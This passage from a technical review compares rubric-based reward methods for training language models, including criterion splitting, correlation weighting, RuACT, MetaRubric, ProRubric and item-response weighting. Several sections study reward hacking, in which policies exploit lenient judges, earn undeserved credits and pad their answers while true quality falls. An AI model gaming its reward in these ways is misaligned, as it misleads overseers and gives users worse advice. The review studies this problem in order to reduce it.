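Shen and colleagues recognize that aggressive splitting can produce criteria that track accidental features of the sample answers, and they rely on the second filter and the stopping rule to limit this. Neither checks whether meeting a criterion makes the answer better for the user. The Surge AI team's principle of testing the smallest *meaningful* unit would have excluded the criterion about metaphors.

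### Correlated criteria

Splitting tends to produce criteria that overlap, so a single strength can earn points several times. Shen and colleagues show why this matters with an upper bound on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong one of two answers. In the simplest case, all m criteria have equal weight and point toward the better answer with the same average strength μ. Their errors have variance σ² and correlate with each other at ρ. Then

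chance of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

As in Kohli's calculation for panels of judges, m criteria with pairwise correlation ρ count as only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, twenty criteria count as about seven.

To reduce double counting, the method gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts correlate. It sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2) × **1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts and **1** is a vector of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, the verdicts on the first two correlate at 0.8, and the third is independent. The first two together receive 67% of the total weight under equal weighting and 60% under this formula. Even if they were near copies, they would still receive about 59%, whereas removing the double counting completely would require 50%.

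The method estimates these correlations without correct verdicts, which saves the cost of collecting them. But it can't separate correlation between the true verdicts, which makes a long rubric more reliable, from correlation between the judge's errors, so it penalizes both.

### When a rubric makes a judge worse

Shen and colleagues first tested their rubrics without training a policy. They had GPT-4o and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters use different kinds of rubric to choose the better of two answers. The pairs of answers came from JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from which they used about 10,200 pairs that people had compared. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

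| Rubric | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
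| Recursive decomposition, correlation weights | 73.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made both judges much worse than using no rubric. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria for adding noise or distracting the judge. Random noise alone should not push accuracy below 50%, but ties may explain part of the drop. A judge using a rubric prefers an answer only if its score is strictly higher, and generic criteria probably gave many pairs equal scores. If ties counted as wrong choices, some of the drop came from criteria too coarse to separate the answers rather than from judges preferring the wrong one.

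Recursive decomposition gave the best results for both judges on both tests. The PPE results are the most convincing, because the test is large and no other kind of rubric did better on it than using no rubric.

GPT-4o's gain of 17.7 points on JudgeBench depends heavily on which model wrote the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, the split rubrics reached 62.3% with correlation weights and 57.4% with equal weights. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them all, the scores were 72.4% and 66.6%. JudgeBench includes many questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects with correct answers, so the rubrics may have passed some of Gemini's knowledge to GPT-4o. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question directly, but they also call for criteria that contain all the information a judge needs.

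### Training on split criteria

Shen and colleagues also trained two policies on about 4,000 everyday prompts, with gpt-oss as the judge. They report that the reward rose by up to 160% with their rubrics and by 10% to 20% with unsplit rubrics or *Chasing the Tail*. These percentages are not comparable, because each policy's reward came from its own rubric. If the maximum reward is 1, a policy that starts at 0.3 on a hard rubric can improve by more than 200%, while one that starts at 0.8 on an easy rubric can improve by at most 25%.

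The differences are much smaller on the independent tests. On BiGGen Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks, splitting the criteria without changing their weights raised a Qwen policy's score from 79.2% to 81.3% and a Llama policy's from 66.9% to 68.6%. On HealthBench-Hard, splitting added 0.8 and 0.4 points. The correlation weights added another 1.5 to 2.5 points in all four comparisons, so choosing the weights well seems to have helped at least as much as splitting the criteria.

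*Chasing the Tail* did about as well as unsplit rubrics in these tests, slightly better with Llama and slightly worse with Qwen. This doesn't refute its argument about excellent and great answers. A competing team ran the comparison with its own models and prompts, and that team's method also depends on finding differences between strong answers.

### Splitting only saturated criteria

*RubricHub* and Recursive Rubric Decomposition finish their rubrics before training starts, using answers from models much stronger than the policy. *RuACT* refines the rubric during training, using the policy's own answers. It keeps a criterion unchanged as long as some answers in the group meet it and others don't.

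When all eight answers meet a criterion, a model proposes narrower versions of it, called children. The model receives only the question and the original criterion, or parent. The judge then checks the eight answers against the children, and the method keeps up to three children that only some of the answers meet. If too few qualify, the model receives the verdicts and tries again.

The children share the parent's weight. For a parent with weight w in a rubric with total weight Z, the contribution to an answer's reward becomes

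(w / Z) × [0.5 × parent's verdict + 0.5 × average of the children's verdicts]

Suppose all eight replies to the patient on warfarin warn about bleeding, which is worth 5 of 12 points. *RuACT* keeps two child criteria, which are that the reply names a warning sign and that it says when to get urgent help. One reply meets both, two meet only one, and five meet neither. The table assumes the replies are equal in every other way.

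| Children met | Number of replies | Points from this criterion, as a share of the total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.417 | +2.12 |
| One | 2 | 0.313 | +0.71 |
| Neither | 5 | 0.208 | −0.71 |

Without the children, all eight replies would have received 0.417 and an advantage of zero.

Keeping the total weight fixed prevents a criterion from becoming more important just because it is split into more pieces, but its influence can still change. A saturated criterion has no effect on the policy, whatever its weight, while its children do. In this example, each child is worth 1.25 points and plain language is worth 1, so a reply that names a warning sign would beat an otherwise equal reply in plainer language.

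Splitting doesn't help much when no answer meets a criterion, since the policy has no successful example to learn from. *RuACT* adds such criteria to the prompt as hints. In a test on 100 of them, this raised the share of answers that met the criterion from 1.1% to 91.3%. The method then trains the policy to match, without the hint, the word probabilities it produces with the hint, but only if an answer written with the hint scores higher overall than all eight answers written without it.

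The table shows average scores on two medical and two scientific tests.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the original rubric | 45.0% | 56.5% |
| Changing weights only | 45.3% | 57.3% |
| Splitting saturated criteria only | 47.0% | 57.3% |
| Hints for unreachable criteria only | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| Both parts of *RuACT* | 47.2% | 59.1% |

Splitting alone gained about 2 points with the smaller model but less than 1 with the larger one, where changing the weights worked equally well. On the two medical tests, the larger model averaged 47.1% with splitting alone and 47.8% with a version of DAPO's method of discarding tied groups, which doesn't require writing or checking child criteria. The judge assessed 93,523 proposed child criteria on eight answers each, or about 750,000 extra verdicts. The method kept only 21% of the proposals.

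### MetaRubric's changing rubric

If the useful criteria depend on what the policy can already do, a rubric refined during one training run might not suit another. Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this in *MetaRubric* with a method that rewrites and reweights criteria during training but doesn't split them.

Finer criteria are meant to fix a problem called Vacuous Credit, in which a judge credits a criterion although the answer contains nothing that meets it. After the content that the criterion required was deleted from 1,000 credited answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Vague wording is one cause. If the criterion is "considers the patient's location", a judge may credit a remark that guidelines differ between regions, while "asks for the patient's location" is harder to misread.

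*MetaRubric* alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor criteria from outweighing essential ones. It also proposes clearer wording for criteria based on the policy's answers. It keeps a revision only if the new wording brings the judge's verdicts on other answers closer to a reference panel's and a separate check confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. The reward also includes checks that the answer contains the required content and supports it with evidence.

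After training, Fan and Yoon restarted from an untrained copy of the 4-billion-parameter policy and kept the final rubric fixed throughout. They tested it on medical conversations from HealthBench-Hard and questions about dental X-rays from MMOral-OPG.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO with a fixed initial rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
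| *MetaRubric* | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Retraining on the final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the gain on the first test and 20.7% on the second, and did worse than ordinary GRPO with the initial rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that requirements emphasized late in training give a different signal to a policy that hasn't yet learned the basics. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly.

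Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they froze the initial wording and weights but kept the rest of *MetaRubric*, the scores were about 9.9 and 22.0, close to those from the final rubric. The revised rubric was therefore no better than the original when held fixed, and the benefit seems to have come from changing the rubric as the policy changed. However, each result comes from a single training run, and differences of a point or so could be chance.

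*RuACT* avoids this problem by choosing child criteria separately for each group of answers. A team that uses a finished dataset such as *RubricHub* cannot do this, so it may need to update its harder criteria as the policy improves.

### Whether new differences reflect quality or judge error

*RuACT* keeps a child criterion if the judge's verdicts on it differ within a group of answers, but judge errors alone can make them differ. Suppose all eight answers in a group meet the criterion and the judge errs at random 5.4% of the time. The eight verdicts would then agree in 0.946⁸, or 64%, of such groups, and the method would wrongly keep the criterion in the other 36%.

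In training, the judge gave all eight answers the same verdict on 64.1% of the proposed child criteria. Random errors at a rate of 5.4% could have produced that figure even if the answers didn't really differ on any of those criteria. The researchers also tested the criteria on fresh answers, but that doesn't rule this out, because the judge makes random errors there too.

A better test is whether the new differences agree with an independent judgment of quality. The researchers collected 2,400 answers in 300 groups and had another language model judge their quality without seeing the rewards. They compared every pair of answers within each group. A pair counted as correct if the rewards ranked it in the same order as the independent judge, and as half correct if the rewards were equal. The last column of the table is estimated from the other two.

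| Reward | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with independent judge | Agreement when rewards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria only | 65.9% | 57.7% | about 62% |
| With children | 88.9% | 60.8% | about 62% |
| With shuffled children | 90.4% | 53.6% | about 54% |

The shuffled child criteria, which no longer matched as the real ones did, separated the most pairs but ranked them hardly better than chance. Selecting criteria only for how well they separate answers would have favored the shuffled ones. The share of groups or pairs with different rewards is therefore a poor guide to whether a finer rubric is working.

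The real child criteria did better. They separated many pairs that had been tied, and the rewards remained about as accurate as before. Assuming they rarely reversed the order of pairs that already had different rewards, they ranked about 63% of the newly separated pairs correctly. GRPO also learns from the other 37% or so, which are ranked the wrong way.

Even the 63% may be too high, because the independent judge was also a language model. Narrower criteria often reward additional details, which favours longer answers, and language-model judges already tend to favour those. If both judges share that preference, they will agree on pairs in which the longer answer is no better. Experts would have to rank some of the newly separated pairs to show how much of the agreement reflects quality.

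## ProRubric: broader criteria against reward hacking

*RubricHub* and *RuACT* add narrower criteria so that a rubric can still distinguish between good answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead proposes ProRubric, which merges 20 to 30 medical criteria into two to five broader ones, because policies trained on the long lists earned higher rubric scores while giving less suitable advice.

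### Why training magnifies systematic judge error

A systematic judge error does more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers have some feature that the judge wrongly rewards. In a test of 1,000 answers, the error inflates about 20 scores and barely changes the average. In training, answers with the feature get higher advantages, so the feature becomes more common, a trend that random errors don't produce. If each update multiplies the odds of the feature by 1.02, the odds grow by a factor of 380 over 300 updates, and 89% of answers then have it.

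Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They add that the evidence is strong only in a narrow range of settings.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran one of the clearest tests in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and they added the bias themselves. A first judge scored each answer normally, and they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected one chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

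The other two settings showed no hacking, perhaps because the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn from the bonus. In the instruction-following runs, hacking began at step 116 for a feature about as common in good answers as in bad ones, but not until step 478 for one that good answers tended to lack. Judge errors that reward features also found in good answers may therefore be exploited first, and a spot check of the judge could easily miss them.

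### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Undeserved reward can come from wrong verdicts or from a rubric that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures these two causes separately. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on *RubricHub*'s rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models provided the reference verdicts.

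They measured wrong verdicts by comparing versions of the policy 25 training steps apart and checking the criteria that the judge had newly credited. A new credit counted as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. They measured the effect of missing criteria by asking judges to rate answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
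| Wrong share of new credits, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench, best score during training | 29.3 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench, final score | 27.7 | 31.6 |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits grew during training, which a test on a fixed set of answers could not have shown. Part of this growth may not be due to reward hacking, because once a policy stops improving, it earns fewer genuine new credits and the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the total. But the HealthBench score also fell after step 200 with the weak judge, losing a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same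 rise in wrong credits with the weak judge.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence when they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench-Hard. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not have made the two curves diverge, but the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the policy changed.

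Even the medical policy trained with the strong judge looked worse when the panel judged without the rubric. The panel preferred it to the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the panel rated them lower for factual correctness, relevance and especially conciseness.

The make-up of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of content criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers nearly tripled in length. Every extra claim could earn points, and few criteria would penalize a false one.

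Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that they trained each configuration only once. They also told the panel, when judging without a rubric, to mark down long lists that contained errors, which may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained policy. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerns things to avoid, overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

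The strong judge also reduced the decline in quality, by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. Some of the damage that looks like a defect in the rubric therefore comes from wrong verdicts. The damage that remains with a strong judge is a better estimate of the effect of missing criteria.

The researchers also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it generate answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the target answers are themselves written to satisfy the rubric, so the method can't detect that the rubric is missing something.

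### How ProRubric regroups a rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum. If each criterion adds its own points, a policy can offset a missed decision with easier points from other criteria.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians agreed on, about whether an answer gets the decision right for the user. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires a referral that is concise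 and direct enough to act on.

The incentive was visible before training. The team edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

ProRubric uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, that follow the stages of a consultation. The model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause listing conditions that void the whole dimension. The judge then gives one verdict for each dimension, which carries the combined weight of its original criteria.

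One training question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Describes whiplash or neck strain as common after collisions | Covers minor and life-threatening causes and links each to the impact |
| Fails if | The answer doesn't say this | The answer gives only harmless causes, doesn't connect the two pains, or states a definite diagnosis |
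| Weight | 7 | 118 |

The whiplash criterion appears to belong to this dimension, along with several others. Mentioning whiplash used to earn 3% of the reward by itself. Now it earns nothing unless the rest of the dimension also holds. If the criteria are independent, the value of meeting one of them is

(weight of the dimension / total weight) × probability that all the other criteria in the dimension hold

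Suppose the dimension has ten criteria, one of which is mentioning whiplash. If each of the other nine holds in 60% of answers, going from never mentioning whiplash to always mentioning it adds about 0.5% of the maximum reward. If each holds in 95% of answers, it adds 32% of the maximum. The policy therefore gains most by completing a dimension that it already nearly satisfies.

Broader criteria make the reward more sensitive to evaluation noise. The four dimensions for this question have weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20, so their effective number is only 2.8. A single wrong verdict on possible causes changes half of the reward, and random errors have little chance to cancel. Large all-or-nothing groups of criteria can also make rewards sparse again. When the team merged all the criteria into one dimension, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of eight.

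### Results with and without a rubric

The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained policy. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
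| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one dimension | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures, and appropriateness rose similarly for an 8-billion-parameter policy, from 29.5 to 45.8. But both policies still scored well below their untrained versions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as a trade-off, because the untrained policy's cautious answers leave out much of what the rubrics require.

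The size of the loss depends heavily on which judge measures it. With the weighted sum, the loss was 28 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main test judge, but only 8 under a judge related to the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also generated ProRubric's dimensions, which could have favoured the method, but dimensions from another model gave similar appropriateness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians, though it did worse on criteria about complex responses.

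Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. Leaving out ties, the untrained medical policy beat the one trained on a weighted sum in 66% of pairs judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 94% judged by GPT-5.6-luna. Against the policy trained with ProRubric, the untrained policy won 33% of pairs judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 80% judged by GPT-5.6-luna. ProRubric is therefore clearly better than the weighted sum in this experiment, but it isn't clear that training with it was better than not training at all.

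### Which part of the change matters

Different weights don't explain the gain. Appropriateness stayed at about 25 with a reweighted rubric that tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, though another set of weights might do better.

Shorter answers don't explain it either, at least over the range tested. Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% and raised appropriateness by about one point. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained policy's, so the result doesn't show that length is harmless. With a moderate KL penalty, ProRubric's answers averaged 4,900 characters and scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. The weighted sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 and 27.7, and its answers stayed long.

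The failure clauses may help a little. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, but this is within the variation between runs, and some wording about failure remained after the removal. In the car accident example, none of the clauses penalizes unnecessary material, which may be one reason ProRubric's answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained policy's.

In the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself. Having fewer requirements can't explain ProRubric's result, because grouping the original criteria word for word recovered 8.9 of its 10.8 points. All-or-nothing verdicts don't seem essential, since partial credit did about as well. Cole's theorem about what pass-or-fail verdicts hide doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns monitoring a policy. Separate dimensions don't seem essential either, since implicit aggregation matched ProRubric.

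This supports the team's explanation, but part of the gain could also come from fewer wrong verdicts. In every version, the judge read the whole rubric in a single call, and Liao and colleagues found that judges become more lenient when they check a long list this way. Grouping the criteria or asking for one score may have made the judge stricter and so reduced its errors. Training with a weighted sum and a separate call for each criterion would help distinguish the two explanations, but the team did not try it.

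Adding a missing criterion also helped. The team added one to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The extra criterion helped about as much as grouping all the others, and the two changes together helped more than either alone. Some improvement was likely because the new criterion is nearly the same as the physician criteria. But the result suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and the ByteDance team's are both partly right.

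Fine-tuning on *RubricHub*'s best-of-six answers raised appropriateness to 66.3. A weighted-sum rubric can apparently work well enough for choosing among six answers and still be a poor target for hundreds of training steps. However, the answers came from a stronger model, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

The medical findings only partly hold in other subjects. On a more general measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered about 3 points and ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria seems to matter there. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage, ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum.

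### The case for specific criteria

Those who favour fine criteria can reply that vague criteria are also easy to exploit. Yang and colleagues point to generic requirements such as "well-organized", which appear in rubrics for many questions. A policy that finds a superficial way to satisfy one of these can use it wherever that requirement appears. Vague wording also makes verdicts noisier, which is partly why *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* recommends maximum viable atomicity instead of just broader criteria.

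The extra criterion about appropriateness illustrates the problem. Adding rubric terms to an answer made the training judge much more likely to fail it, but deleting the answer's key sentence hardly changed the verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed samples of the failures and judged 52% to 67% of them unwarranted. The criterion seems to have worked mainly as a length penalty, which helped because these answers were too long. The same error could do harm in another task.

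Broad dimensions also combine several requirements, and judges often give credit when an answer meets only some of them. In the car accident example, a judge who made that mistake could award half of the reward at once. The edits made before training offer slight evidence of this problem. Partly satisfying a criterion raised ProRubric's reward by 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the weighted sum and 1.1 for the original criteria in groups, although differences this small may be noise.

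Specific criteria are also easier to audit. A reviewer can check whether an answer deserved credit for mentioning whiplash by looking for the word, but to find a mistake in the credit given for the whole dimension on possible causes, the reviewer has to repeat most of the judgement.

Several remedies keep the specific criteria. In one, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group, so that no shortcut earns points every time. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping half the criteria raised the late-training score from the stronger judge from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. This slowed the hacking but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method.

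*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes two other approaches: training a dedicated judge on human verdicts and adding negative criteria as new exploits appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training. None of these studies compares its remedy with ProRubric. The ProRubric experiments also do not test whether grouping still helps when the training judge is strong.

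The results support grouping criteria when failing one makes meeting the others nearly worthless, as in medical triage. They don't support replacing specific wording with vague wording, since grouping the original criteria produced most of the medical gain. A designer could also ask for a separate verdict on each specific criterion, then have a program award the group's points only if every verdict is positive. Reviewers could still check each verdict.

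Such a rule would suit a lenient judge better than a strict one. Suppose a group has eight criteria, and the judge wrongly credits 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 5% of met ones, with independent errors. An answer that misses two criteria would then pass less than 1% of the time, but one that meets all eight would pass only 66% of the time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not test this rule, because its judge returned a single verdict for each group.

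## Rubric Response Theory: weighting verdicts by how informative they are

A team can judge specific criteria separately, without merging them, and change how it combines the verdicts. The usual weighted sum gives a criterion the same points whether its verdicts are good evidence of quality or mostly noise. Educational test designers faced a similar problem with exam questions, and researchers have recently applied the solution to rubric training.

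### Item response theory

Two pupils who each get 12 of 20 questions right receive the same mark, even if one solved much harder questions. Item response theory instead estimates a pupil's ability from the whole pattern of answers. It gives each question two numbers. Difficulty is the ability at which a pupil has an even chance of getting the question right, and discrimination is how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. If weak pupils get a badly worded question right as often as strong ones do, its discrimination is near zero, and a right answer is very weak evidence of ability.

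The standard two-parameter formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(z − b)))

where z is the pupil's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination. To apply it to a rubric, treat an answer as the pupil and each criterion as a question, so that z becomes the answer's quality.

Here are two replies to the patient on warfarin, with invented values for three criteria.

| Criterion | Discrimination | Difficulty | Reply A | Reply B |
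|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | 2 | 0 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 1 | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 0.5 | −1 | Met | Met |

Both replies meet two criteria. Suppose that quality follows a standard bell curve before anyone sees the verdicts. The most probable quality is then the value of z that equals the sum of a × (verdict − P) over the criteria. For reply A this is 0.415:

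2 × (1 − 0.696) + 1 × (0 − 0.358) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.670) = 0.415

The estimate for reply B is −0.036. Reply A gets the higher estimate because it meets the criterion that best separates good replies from bad ones.

This formula ranks answers by the total discrimination of the criteria they meet, which is 2.5 for reply A and 1.5 for reply B. A sum weighted by discrimination would give the same ranking, though the estimates themselves also depend on the difficulty of the criteria.

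Difficulty affects how answers rank if Φ(a(z − b)) replaces the standard formula, where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in Cole's pass-rate formula. Suppose two criteria have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. An answer that meets only the hard criterion gets an estimate of 0.62, and one that meets only the easy criterion gets 0.43. The standard formula would give both answers the same estimate.

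### How Rubric Response Theory sets the reward

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric Response Theory, which uses the bell-curve version to compute rewards for GRPO. An exam board can estimate a question's difficulty from thousands of pupils, but a criterion written for one prompt may apply to only a few groups of eight answers. The method therefore trains a small network to predict a criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

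The team first fits this network to stored verdicts on the training prompts. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a judge, GPT-5.5, gives a verdict on every criterion.
2. The algorithm holds the network's predictions fixed and finds the most probable quality of each answer. GRPO uses this quality as the reward.
3. The algorithm holds the qualities fixed and adjusts the network slightly, so that the observed verdicts become more probable.

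The third step is meant to keep the difficulties up to date as the policy improves. It helps a little. The correlation between predicted and actual pass rates at the next training step was 0.596 with these updates and 0.579 without them. Each update takes less than three seconds in a training step of about 38 minutes.

Yazdani and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, a fixed set of weights makes the best use of the verdicts at every level of quality only when all the criteria have the same difficulty and discrimination. This result is the main theoretical argument for replacing the weighted sum.

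They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science rubrics from *RubricHub*, science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and human-written rubrics from RubricBench. The table shows the average share of rubric points the policies earned on new prompts. POW3R and DIVA are simpler methods that give more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary between answers.

| Reward used in training | Share of points |
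|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| Weighted sum (ordinary GRPO) | 73.8% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Rubric Response Theory, difficulty from pass rates only | 73.8% to 73.9% |
| Rubric Response Theory, network fixed during training | 75.2% |
| Rubric Response Theory, network updated | 75.5% |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points, and by the same margin on the unweighted share of criteria met. POW3R, which needs no model of quality, achieved about half of this gain. The version that took difficulties from observed pass rates and gave every criterion the same discrimination gained almost nothing, so the benefit seems to come from what the network learns from the text.

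Most of the improvement was on harder criteria. On the *RubricHub* medical and science rubrics, the method beat GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points on every group of criteria that the untrained policy met less than 75% of the time. This makes sense, because a pass raises the estimate most when the expected pass rate is low. If that rate is 10%, a pass moves the estimate about nine times as strongly as a failure does.

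That could also be a weakness, since rubric judges tend to credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, and a false pass on a hard criterion would earn a large reward. If the false passes are random, the network should learn a low discrimination for that criterion, which would reduce their effect on the reward.

The 1.7 points come from one training run per reward. The method finished 0.2 points behind GRPO with a second policy and 0.1 points ahead with a third. On HealthBench and ResearchQA, whose rubrics were not used in training, it led by 0.1 to 0.7 points across the three policies. The gain in scores is therefore not well established.

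The effect on length was more consistent, with shorter answers than GRPO in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset. With a 2-billion-parameter policy, typical answer length grew by 22% during training, compared with 134% under GRPO, for nearly the same score. Yazdani and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is encouraging because answers grew much longer in the experiments on reward hacking.

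The method can't separate answers with identical verdicts. Between 52% and 81% of the criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, so weighting verdicts doesn't replace splitting saturated criteria.

### Choosing which criteria to judge

The same model can reduce the number of judge calls. A verdict is most useful when its outcome is uncertain, and Fisher information measures this expected usefulness. For a criterion with a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.64 if the answer has a 50% chance of passing, 0.34 at 90% and 0.07 at 99%. The information also grows with the square of the discrimination.

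For each unjudged criterion, the algorithm adds up the information that the criterion would provide about each of the eight answers. The judge then assesses all eight on the criterion with the highest total. The algorithm updates the estimated qualities and chooses another criterion, repeating the process until it reaches its budget.

A policy trained with half the criteria met about as many criteria as one trained by ordinary GRPO on every verdict. GRPO lost 2.3 points when it used a random half of the criteria. On the medical rubrics, judge calls per step fell from about 7,700 to 3,900, and the whole step took 24% less time.

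However, halving the amount of judging removes the method's advantage over GRPO, which was 1.2 points when the same version used the full set of verdicts. A budget of 80% kept most of the improvement but saved less judging.

### When the criteria do not share one quality

Rubric Response Theory assumes that every criterion on a rubric measures the same underlying quality, and that verdicts on different criteria are independent once this quality is known. Exam designers choose questions to make these assumptions roughly true, but rubric writers usually want their criteria to cover different qualities. For example, a medical rubric might cover thoroughness, clarity and safety, and a reply can do well on one of these and badly on another.

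Yazdani and colleagues tested the assumption and found that the fitted quality accounts for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Most of the rest is between criteria with similar wording. But there was little dependence to explain. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between verdicts on two criteria was only 0.04 for the medical rubrics and 0.09 to 0.12 for the others.

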